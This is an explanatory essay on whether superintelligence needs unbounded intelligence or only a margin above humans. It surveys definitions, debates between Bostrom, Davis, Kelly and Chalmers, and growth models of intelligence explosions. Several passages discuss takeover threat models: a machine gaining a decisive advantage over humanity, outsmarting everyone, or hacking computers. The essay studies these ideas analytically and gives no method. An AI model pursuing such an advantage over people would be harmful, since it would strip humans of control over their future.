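# Does superintelligence require unlimited intelligence, or only ability above the human range?

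## The question and how it arose

Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all the cognitive tasks that matter. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether machines could reach that level and what would follow if they did. A recurring objection is that worrying about superintelligence assumes intelligence can grow without limit, or that a clever enough machine could do almost anything. The usual answer is that a machine would only have to be far enough above people in the abilities that count, and that a limit on intelligence is little reassurance if it lies well above the human level. Much of the dispute comes from treating how high intelligence can go and how high it would have to go to be dangerous as the same question.

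### Terms

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, whatever mechanism produces it. A traveler who arrives in a strange city without speaking the language and still finds a bed, a meal and a job shows intelligence. A pocket calculator has very little, because it beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. This definition is based on one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who gathered more than seventy definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks their definition among the closest to a consensus in the field.

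The definition leaves out consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers did the same in *The Singularity* (2010), reasoning that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

The human range is the span of ability on a given task, from ordinary people to the best human who has ever lived. Chess players measure ability with the Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, a beginner might rate around 1000 and a strong club player 1800, and the highest human rating to date is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

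A ceiling is the best performance that any possible system could reach on a task, given physics and the available information. Tic-tac-toe has a low ceiling. A bright child can learn to play without ever losing, and no machine, however powerful, could do better than draw against that child.

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, but chess has plenty, since Stafford puts the ratings of the best programs above 3600, some 700 points above Carlsen's. Under the rating formula, a player rated 700 points lower should score fewer than two points in a hundred games. The figure is rough, because people and top programs seldom play in the same pool. Nobody knows how good the best possible chess would be, so 700 points is a minimum. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a task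 can also have little headroom because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They give long-range weather forecasting as a likely case.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The question gets its urgency from an idea of the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under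 control. Chalmers omits this condition when quoting the passage, but Gizmodo includes it.

This reasoning does not require unlimited intelligence. Each step requires only that a somewhat better machine be possible, and the series can stop when no further improvement is possible.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched an earlier version of the same route. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then pay many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more again to reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed the date would be 1978. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, and that machines might turn out to be quick at translation, music and poetry but uninspired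 by the standards of gifted people. He called this a possible "ceiling to the intelligence of machines" and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. His notion of a ceiling is narrower than the one defined above, because it lies within the human range and applies only to machines. An editor's note printed with the essay raised a different doubt, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

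Writers later began to call the explosion "the singularity", which introduced the idea of infinity, because in mathematics the word can mean a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers distinguished a very strict sense of the term, in which speed and intelligence become infinite, from a core sense, which refers only to Good's explosion. He used the core sense throughout. He noted that physics gives no reason to expect the growth to continue forever, but he thought it unlikely, "on the face of it", that human brains are even close to the physical limits, so machines might still far exceed human capacity.

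His argument has two premises. The first is that there will be machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+). The second is that, if there are, there will also be machines at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse (AI++). The step from AI+ to AI++ requires that intelligence can rise far above the human level, but not that it can rise without limit.

### Davis's charges and Bensinger's reply

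The dispute over limits to intelligence became explicit in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that machines of roughly human intelligence would probably soon lead to far more intelligent ones, with a serious danger of catastrophe. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He praised its early chapters but listed assumptions he thought unwarranted. One was that intelligence is "a potentially infinite quantity" with a single well-defined value. Another was that great intelligence entails "virtual omnipotence".

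In a footnote, Davis considerably softens his charge that Bostrom treats intelligence as infinite. He means a quantity that might have no bounds except those set by the finite size of the universe and other cosmological facts. His complaint is therefore mainly that any limits Bostrom accepts are too remote to matter to his argument, rather than that Bostrom believes in a literal infinity. Davis also expected Bostrom to call this treatment of intelligence a simplification. He replied that important parts of Bostrom's case depend on it, especially the forecast that machines would pass quickly from the human level to far above it. The charge therefore concerns the speed of machines' improvement at least as much as the level they could reach.

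For the charge of omnipotence Davis pointed to Bostrom's scenarios. The machine soon acquires technology and powers of persuasion far beyond anything that existed before, and it can easily outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. If things go well, it virtually eliminates the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and by ruling alone it puts an end to the risk of war. Davis saw essentially no limit in these pages to what a machine could do by virtue of being superintelligent. (He also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, and that greater speed does more than save time.)

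Rob Bensinger replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He wrote that Bostrom does not claim that intelligence can be infinite or that it can produce omnipotence. Bostrom also warns that physical limits would break the pattern described by the growth equations in his book. Bensinger argued that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees because of their intelligence and accumulated knowledge, even though there is much humans cannot do, and that a machine could have the same advantage over humanity without being "magical or all-powerful". A decisive advantage here means a lead large enough for one party to get its way against the combined opposition of all others. For example, people cannot stop an earthquake or live to two hundred, but the future of wild chimpanzees still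 depends on what people do with the forests.

Bensinger has the stronger argument about infinity, and Davis partly concedes the point in a footnote. They disagree less about omnipotence than it seems. A machine that could defeat the united efforts of everyone alive would have a decisive advantage without being omnipotent. Bensinger thinks such an advantage is possible, while Davis thinks Bostrom assumed it too easily. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a limited advantage can be enough, but a separate argument is needed to show that machines would ever gain as large a lead over people as people have over chimpanzees.

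### Kelly's five assumptions

Three years later the writer Kevin Kelly brought the charge to a wider public. Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, held that fear of a takeover by superhuman AI rests on five assumptions, none of which had any evidence behind it:

1. AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. Engineers will give machines a general-purpose intelligence like the human kind.
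3. Human intelligence can run on silicon.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly challenged the assumption that intelligence can expand without limit by using an analogy. No known physical dimension is infinite, he argued, so it is reasonable to think that reason is finite too. He then asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" and suggested that humans may already be at the maximum or only a short distance below it.

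These two objections differ greatly in force. Chalmers and Bostrom had already granted that intelligence is finite. A limit at or just above the human level would be a stronger objection, because it would leave no room for superintelligence. But Kelly only asks whether there is such a limit and gives no evidence for it, and parts of his essay count against it. He says that artificial minds already exceed humans in certain dimensions and will exceed them in many more, though he denies that any single machine will do everything better. He ends by admitting that he could be wrong and that the probability of a superhuman AI is low but above zero.

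Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, which also takes up Kelly's separate objection that intelligence is not one quantity. Felten argued that superintelligence could exist even if all five assumptions were false, because it "only needs to outperform us". The logic is sound, but it addresses only whether such a machine could exist. The last assumption is about what the machine could accomplish, and if Kelly is right to reject it, a superintelligence might exist but change less than people fear.

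Some people who worry about AI, and not only their critics, imagine a godlike machine. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Michael Wulfsohn (2018) wrote that he kept thinking about a sudden, all-controlling superintelligence, though he would have put its probability well below one half, and that milder possibilities felt unreal. Heninger and Johnson likewise report that people often assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. When their essay appeared on LessWrong, a commenter in the thread *superintelligence is not omniscience* complained that it conflated two ideas. The commenter argued that there is ample room for ability above the human level, but that a superintelligence would still not be omniscient.

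That is now close to the stated position of many who expect superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, but that even a large margin over humans does not imply omniscience or omnipotence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to end in disaster, also do not base their case on unlimited intelligence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book, says that machines could get near the limits of physical possibility, and that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage.

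Skeptics have shifted as well. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, treats self-improving AI as a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s, and links to Good's paper. His main complaint is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not produce one. This complaint does not depend on an upper limit on intelligence.

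### Three claims of different strength

The word "superintelligence" can refer to at least three claims about what is possible. A simplified way to compare them is to imagine a single scale of intelligence and ask where its ceiling lies.

- **Unbounded intelligence:** there is no ceiling. Whatever level a system reaches, a higher one is possible.
- **Vastly superhuman machines:** the ceiling is at least as far above the best humans as they are above other animals. People call such machines godlike, but they are finite.
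- **Modestly superhuman machines:** the ceiling is high enough for a machine to beat the best humans across the board, if only by a margin that people could still describe and partly follow.

Each claim is weaker than the one before it. If intelligence has no ceiling, no limit on the scale rules out a vastly superhuman machine, and if there is room for a vastly superhuman machine, there is room for a modestly superhuman one. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best humans are at 100, "modestly superhuman" begins at 120 and "vastly superhuman" begins at 1,000. A proof that the ceiling is at a million would refute only the claim that intelligence is unbounded. A ceiling at 500 would also rule out vastly superhuman machines, but not modestly superhuman ones. Only a ceiling below 120 would refute all three claims.

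Kelly argues that nothing physical is infinite, which shows at most that intelligence has a ceiling somewhere, perhaps at a million. He also asks whether humans are the limit, which would put the ceiling close to 100. Answering that question would take evidence about how much room there is above the best human minds.

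## How far above humans each definition sets the bar

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every person in every intellectual activity. Later definitions also require the machine to surpass humans, but they vary in whom it must surpass, at what share of tasks, and by how much.

Bostrom gave the best-known definition, in two versions. In 1997 he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In his 2014 book he described one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a wording reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). In the later version, he does not specify which humans the machine must exceed.

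Chalmers ranked AI+ and AI++ above plain AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human. He used the word "superintelligence" only for AI++.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a finer scale that rates AI systems from level 0 to level 5. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to match the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. Level 5 requires it to outperform everyone. A system that does so across a wide range of tasks is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

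Three more definitions date from 2025 and 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the term ASI to AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, as quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, set a higher bar than any of these for whom the machine must outperform.

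| Definition | Better than whom | At what share of tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Humans, unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Chalmers, AI+ | The most intelligent human | Overall intelligence, not a count of tasks | Any margin |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | Overall intelligence, not a count of tasks | At least as far as that human is beyond a mouse |
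| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Every human | A very high share, probably below 100% | Any margin |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Every human | Almost every mental task | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute (2025) | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Large groups of experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |

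### Whom the machine has to beat

A machine could be more capable than any individual human and still be less capable than an organization. No single person could design and build an airliner, but companies with many thousands of employees do it routinely.

Genewein and colleagues set a high bar. An ASI must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do it in a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, that means outdoing 300,000 years of expert work in about one year.

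The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the bar would keep rising, because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI to solve the problem for them, and no machine could ever outperform "humans". The paper also considers calling a system an ASI once it does as well alone as with a large group of people helping it, but does not adopt this definition, partly because it might set the bar much higher.

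Yudkowsky and Soares leave some doubt about which bar they mean. In a longer extract in *Book Review*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, they worry about machines "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". But they apply the label ASI as soon as a machine exceeds each human individually, which could happen much earlier. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is clearer, reserving "superintelligence" for intellectual feats beyond any human or collection of humans. At minimum, Aguirre pictures many AGIs, each far more capable than the top human expert and running at a hundred times human speed.

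Even the lower bar is hard to test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability, and that the uncertainty in a sample's maximum is hard to estimate. Testers could show that a machine beats 99 in 100 people in the sample, but that would tell them little about whether it beats the best physicist alive. Chess is unusual in that its best players compete in public and have ratings.

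### What share of tasks it must win

Good required superiority in all intellectual activities, which is too strict. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything except cooking fine cuisine. That machine would not meet Good's definition, but it could still cure cancer or conquer the earth. A machine also cannot beat people at literally everything, because people can already do some tasks perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe. Definitions with phrases such as "virtually all" or "almost every" allow both kinds of exception.

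Nobody has settled how many exceptions to allow. Morris and colleagues decline to give a figure. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They also don't specify which tasks should be included, saying only that they should be cognitive tasks that people value in real life.

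The choice of tasks can matter more than the percentage. A system that solves every mathematics problem but fails every errand would score 90% on a test with 900 problems and 100 errands, but only 10% on a test with 100 problems and 900 errands.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticized the scale for recognizing only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, and proposed five. Their version would better describe systems that fall between a chess program and an ASI, but someone would still have to choose the tasks.

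### By how much

Most definitions are vaguest about how far above humans a superintelligence must be. Bostrom writes "greatly" and the Future of Life Institute "significantly". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that a superintelligence can go "far beyond" human performance. None of them gives a number. The wording also changes when others report it. Bloomberg Law's article on the institute's statement, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), changed "significantly outperform" to "vastly more capable". The difference matters for a proposed ban because a modestly superhuman machine might meet the first description but not the second.

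Level 5 on the DeepMind scale does not require a system to beat humans by any particular margin. A chess program rated 2883, one point above Carlsen's record, would count as superhuman at chess, though it would score barely more than half the points against Carlsen at his peak. Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might do things people cannot do at all, such as communicating with animals by finding patterns in their calls. A system could therefore do far more kinds of things than people can while being only slightly better than them at each human task.

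Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, makes a rare attempt to specify the margin. His definition requires a superintelligence to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. This is testable, but it need not be a high bar, because statistical significance only shows that a lead is probably real, and even a tiny lead becomes significant if the test is long enough. In 10,000 head-to-head trials, winning 51% is just enough for significance by the usual standard.

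Chalmers's comparison with a mouse sets a different bar for AI++ depending on how one measures distance. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some scale of intelligence and the most intelligent human scores 100. AI++ begins at 199 if distance means the difference between scores, and at 10,000 if it means their ratio. Chalmers noted that his argument could succeed on one scale and fail on a rescaled version of it, so he asked for a measure that agrees well enough with intuitive judgments of intelligence. He also suggested fixing AI++ at some multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Speed alone does not count toward his thresholds, whereas an ASI in the 2026 DeepMind paper has to be faster as well as better.

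None of these definitions requires unbounded intelligence. Each compares the machine with something finite, such as a person, a group of people, or the gap between a person and a mouse. Chalmers pointed out that his chain of ever better machines could stop after a hundred steps, for example, as long as those steps were enough to reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical endpoint of intelligence, a mathematical agent called AIXI that no computer could run exactly, but they place ASI below it.

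### Three hard cases

Every definition in the table excludes the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero because they do only one thing. Morris and colleagues class them as "Superhuman Narrow AI". Looser uses of "superintelligence" include them. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, from AI Myths, objects that if superintelligence just means exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator qualifies.

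A system equal to the top expert in every field at once is harder to classify. No human has ever been the best at everything, so on almost any overall measure it would be more intelligent than the most intelligent person. That makes it AI+, though well short of AI++. Read strictly, level 5 requires a system to beat the best person in each field, and this one only matches them, so it would be at level 4. It also wouldn't meet the definition in the Future of Life Institute's statement, which requires a significant lead.

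Genewein and colleagues suggest that even a system at ordinary expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. One copy of the system would presumably lose to tens of thousands of experts. But Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies, and that many copies of the world's best experts might well win.

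This is close to what some developers say they expect. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which he calls "powerful AI". People who disagree about whether superintelligence is near may therefore expect the same kind of AI and disagree only about what to call it.

The remaining case is a system that proves famous theorems but fails at ordinary errands, such as returning a faulty kettle for a refund. AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes systems that outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but remain "spikey", with serious weaknesses.

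On the DeepMind scale, a general system's rating depends on the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 this put the leading chatbots at level 1 overall, although they had reached level 2 at writing short essays and simple programs. The theorem prover would also get a low overall rating, despite its superhuman mathematics. The other definitions that count tasks wouldn't count it as superintelligent either, as long as errands make up more than a small share of the tasks.

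A system that falls short of a definition of superintelligence may still be dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that an AI need only be superior to humans in a few strategic domains to be dangerous. For instance, a system skilled at breaking into computers could do great harm even if it could not manage an everyday task such as returning a kettle.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

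In an essay on his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because every mind is a mixture of strong and weak abilities. He says people wrongly picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that rises from small animals to geniuses and beyond. If they were right, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, but they have no measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects machines to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman. Three years earlier, Davis had similarly criticized Bostrom for treating intelligence as having a "one-dimensional value".

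Kelly also argues that because engineering always involves trade-offs, a machine that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialized one. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average human at every physical task, and he expects the same to hold for mental tasks.

The simplest reply is to compare task by task. If one mind is better at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, so no single scale is needed. Two minds may be impossible to rank if each is better at something, but a few exceptions usually change little. Suppose a machine scores 10 points higher than the best human on 99 tasks and 50 points lower on the hundredth. It has the higher average as long as the hundredth task gets less than a sixth of the total weight. Squirrels are better than humans at remembering where acorns are buried, for example,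 but few people would give that task so much weight.

Most of the definitions in the table already work this way, because they count tasks. Chalmers's do not, and he dealt with the objection directly. Chalmers restated his argument without the word "intelligence", using two separate abilities that he called G and H. G is an ability that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability. Programming might be an example. H is an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. His argument then needs three assumptions:

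1. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. Large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H.

If all three hold and nothing interferes, G grows rapidly and H grows with it. The argument does not require all mental abilities to rise together. H does not even have to rise with G directly, as long as systems with more G are better at creating systems with H. In his reply to Davis for MIRI, Bensinger found this version more plausible than the one that relies on intelligence.

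Bostrom had also rejected the idea that a single score could describe a machine. He imagined learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and wrote that "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do". It might lack the general intelligence of a normal adult and instead be a collection of special-purpose programs for solving the puzzles in intelligence tests. The score would mean little, because IQ tests rank people against other people, and 6,455 is more than 400 standard deviations above the average. Davis was right that Bostrom often writes as though intelligence were one quantity, but Bostrom offered this as a simplification. Bensinger cites another passage in which Bostrom says that a many-dimensional profile of abilities could replace the single measure in his book.

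In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the objection's premise that intelligence is not a single quantity. They add that gains in intelligence may not always lead to gains in power. But they argue that humans are clearly ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, which shows that a gap can be obvious without a scale to measure it.

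Kelly's argument from trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because a superintelligence only has to beat people, even if some specialized programs beat it. It can also use those programs. A general system that plays chess badly can run Stockfish to find a good move. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems with their built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

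Kelly's objection still applies to claims about overall margins. A lead of 700 points at chess and a lead in writing contracts have no common unit, so nobody can add them up without deciding how much each is worth. The total also depends on the formula. Chojecki gives AI systems ten scores between 0 and 1 and combines them with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine of them and 0.01 on the tenth gets 0.63, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.90. The objection only slightly weakens the definition "better than the best humans at nearly everything," but "as far above humans as humans are above mice" is much harder to make precise.

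People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines. He finds it more plausible that a self-amplifying ability would raise the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy, and he has doubts about whether it would raise wisdom. Bensinger likewise leaves open whether a machine that kept improving its own programming would get much better at strategy or persuasion, or whether those abilities would lag far behind. A machine's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about its power to persuade, so persuasion needs to be tested separately.

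If intelligence is many abilities, each task has its own upper limit. The best humans may be close to the limit on one task and far below it on another.

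## Whether intelligence can grow without limit

Infinity enters the debate because some simple equations for machines that improve machines give an infinite value after only a few years. Nobody has proposed a design for an infinitely intelligent machine.

### Growth models that reach infinity

The best-known example concerns speed. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published the argument in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that machines as able as people take over the job. The first doubling takes the machines two years. They then run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one year, and the doublings after that take six months, three months and so on. The total time in years is

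2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

The infinite series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... never adds up to more than 4, because each term covers half of the remaining distance. Speed would therefore double infinitely often within four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent, intelligence would exceed every finite level in the same four years.

The argument depends on large assumptions, which are easiest to see in the later doublings. After twenty doublings, the machines run about a million times as fast as at the start, and two minutes of the four years remain. They have to complete the next doubling in one minute, including manufacturing the new chips. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere.

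Bostrom's 2014 book has a model of intelligence itself. As the philosopher David Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), it makes the rate of improvement equal to the design effort that goes into a machine, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Bostrom supposes that the machine's own share of the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. He also supposes that the difficulty falls as 1/I, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. If people add a constant effort c, the equation is

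dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ (1/I) = (c + I) × I

If a machine already contributes as much effort to its own improvement as the people working on it, and those people alone would double its intelligence every 18 months, then the first doubling takes 7.5 months and the next takes less than five. Its intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and is infinite at 18 months. Bostrom did not expect this to happen. He warned in the book that physical limits would break the pattern, as Bensinger pointed out in his reply to Davis.

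In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord examined what models of intelligence explosions need to reach infinity. Many of them use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is some measure of a machine's ability and k and r are constants. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and A doubles at regular intervals but stays finite. If r is above 1, even at 1.001, A reaches infinity at a definite date.

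Ord's main objection is that these equations treat improvement as continuous, when it comes in steps. Somebody or something has to design, build and start using each system before it can help create the next. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any period, and ability stays finite however much each step adds. For ability to become infinite in a finite time, the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as in the series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + …. Shrinking toward zero isn't enough, because series such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grow without limit. The improvements must also add up to an infinite total, though each one can be small.

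Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but such changes are a tiny part of what makes AI better.

A minimum generation time would keep the machines' speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it may leave most of the growth. Suppose each doubling in the speed series takes at least a month. The machines would still double their speed six times in the first four years and once a month after that, so by the end of the fifth year they would be more than 250,000 times as fast as at the start. Whether they could sustain this pace is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether growth can be infinite.

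Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on these models believes the infinite value is realistic. Physicists usually take an infinity in an equation as a sign that the equation has stopped applying. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the word "singularity", preferred an equation that grows faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity. He found it hard to see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

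Thorstad cites the example of the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted an equation of this kind to the growth of the world's population. The equation gave an infinite population on November 13, 2026. Population growth slowed decades before that date, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

### How many steps the argument needs

Chalmers's own argument for superintelligence has the form of a mathematical induction, a proof that moves from each whole number to the next:

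1. If machines ever exceed the most intelligent human, there will be a first machine in the series, AI₁, that is more intelligent than its maker.
2. Each machine in the series will create a significantly more intelligent one, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it.
3. If the series continues, it will eventually arrive at superintelligence.

The argument depends most on step 2, which assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He concedes that this might not hold "all the way to infinity", but replies that it only has to hold for long enough. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation gains 10%, the 49th generation is the first to reach it, at about 107 times human intelligence. The conclusion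 would still hold if intelligence stopped increasing after that.

Chalmers also describes how the series might level off, with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, they compound to only about 21% above the starting point, however long the series runs. Shrinking gains don't always lead to such a low limit, though, as some invented cases show.

| Gains in successive generations | Generations to reach 100 times the start | Final level |
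|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 49 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% (each half the last) | Never | 1.21 times the start |
| 100%, 90%, 81% (each nine-tenths of the last) | 9 | About 3,500 times the start |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the number of the generation) | About 6 × 10¹⁹ | No limit |

In the third row, the gains shrink toward zero and intelligence has a ceiling, but it still increases more than a hundredfold in nine generations. In the fourth row, intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe, even at one generation per second. Unlimited growth is therefore neither necessary for superintelligence nor enough to produce it in practice. The outcome depends on how large the gains are at first and how quickly they shrink.

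### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad thinks the gains will shrink too quickly for an intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. What he denies is that self-improvement will then carry them, at an accelerating pace, to intelligence orders of magnitude above it. He argues that so unusual a claim needs strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

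- **Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a regular pace, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold.
- **One slow part holds up the whole.** If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast.
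- **Resources and physical laws intervene.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

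Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had observed that a fairly small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

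This reply is convincing, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with little direct support. The general reasons are less decisive. That ideas get harder to find does not settle the matter, because machines that do research also increase the supply of researchers. Ord describes a model from economics that sets these effects against each other. In it, A is the efficiency of AI software, which determines how many artificial researchers a given stock of computers can run. The exponent r in the growth equation is then

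r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help (at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts), and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 and growth accelerates. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Both cases have diminishing returns. But the model describes a growing number of researchers of fixed ability, so even the first case is not strictly an intelligence explosion.

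The argument from linear gains depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic. If a chess program gains the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor each year. Its progress is therefore linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. This doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the other tasks, but it shows that "linear" is not a neutral description of progress in chess or Go.

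Experience since 2022 supports both sides. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar still grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these increase what they call effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Progress has continued even though transistor growth has slowed, but it relies on spending that cannot keep rising at this rate, since ten more years would multiply it by nearly 10,000.

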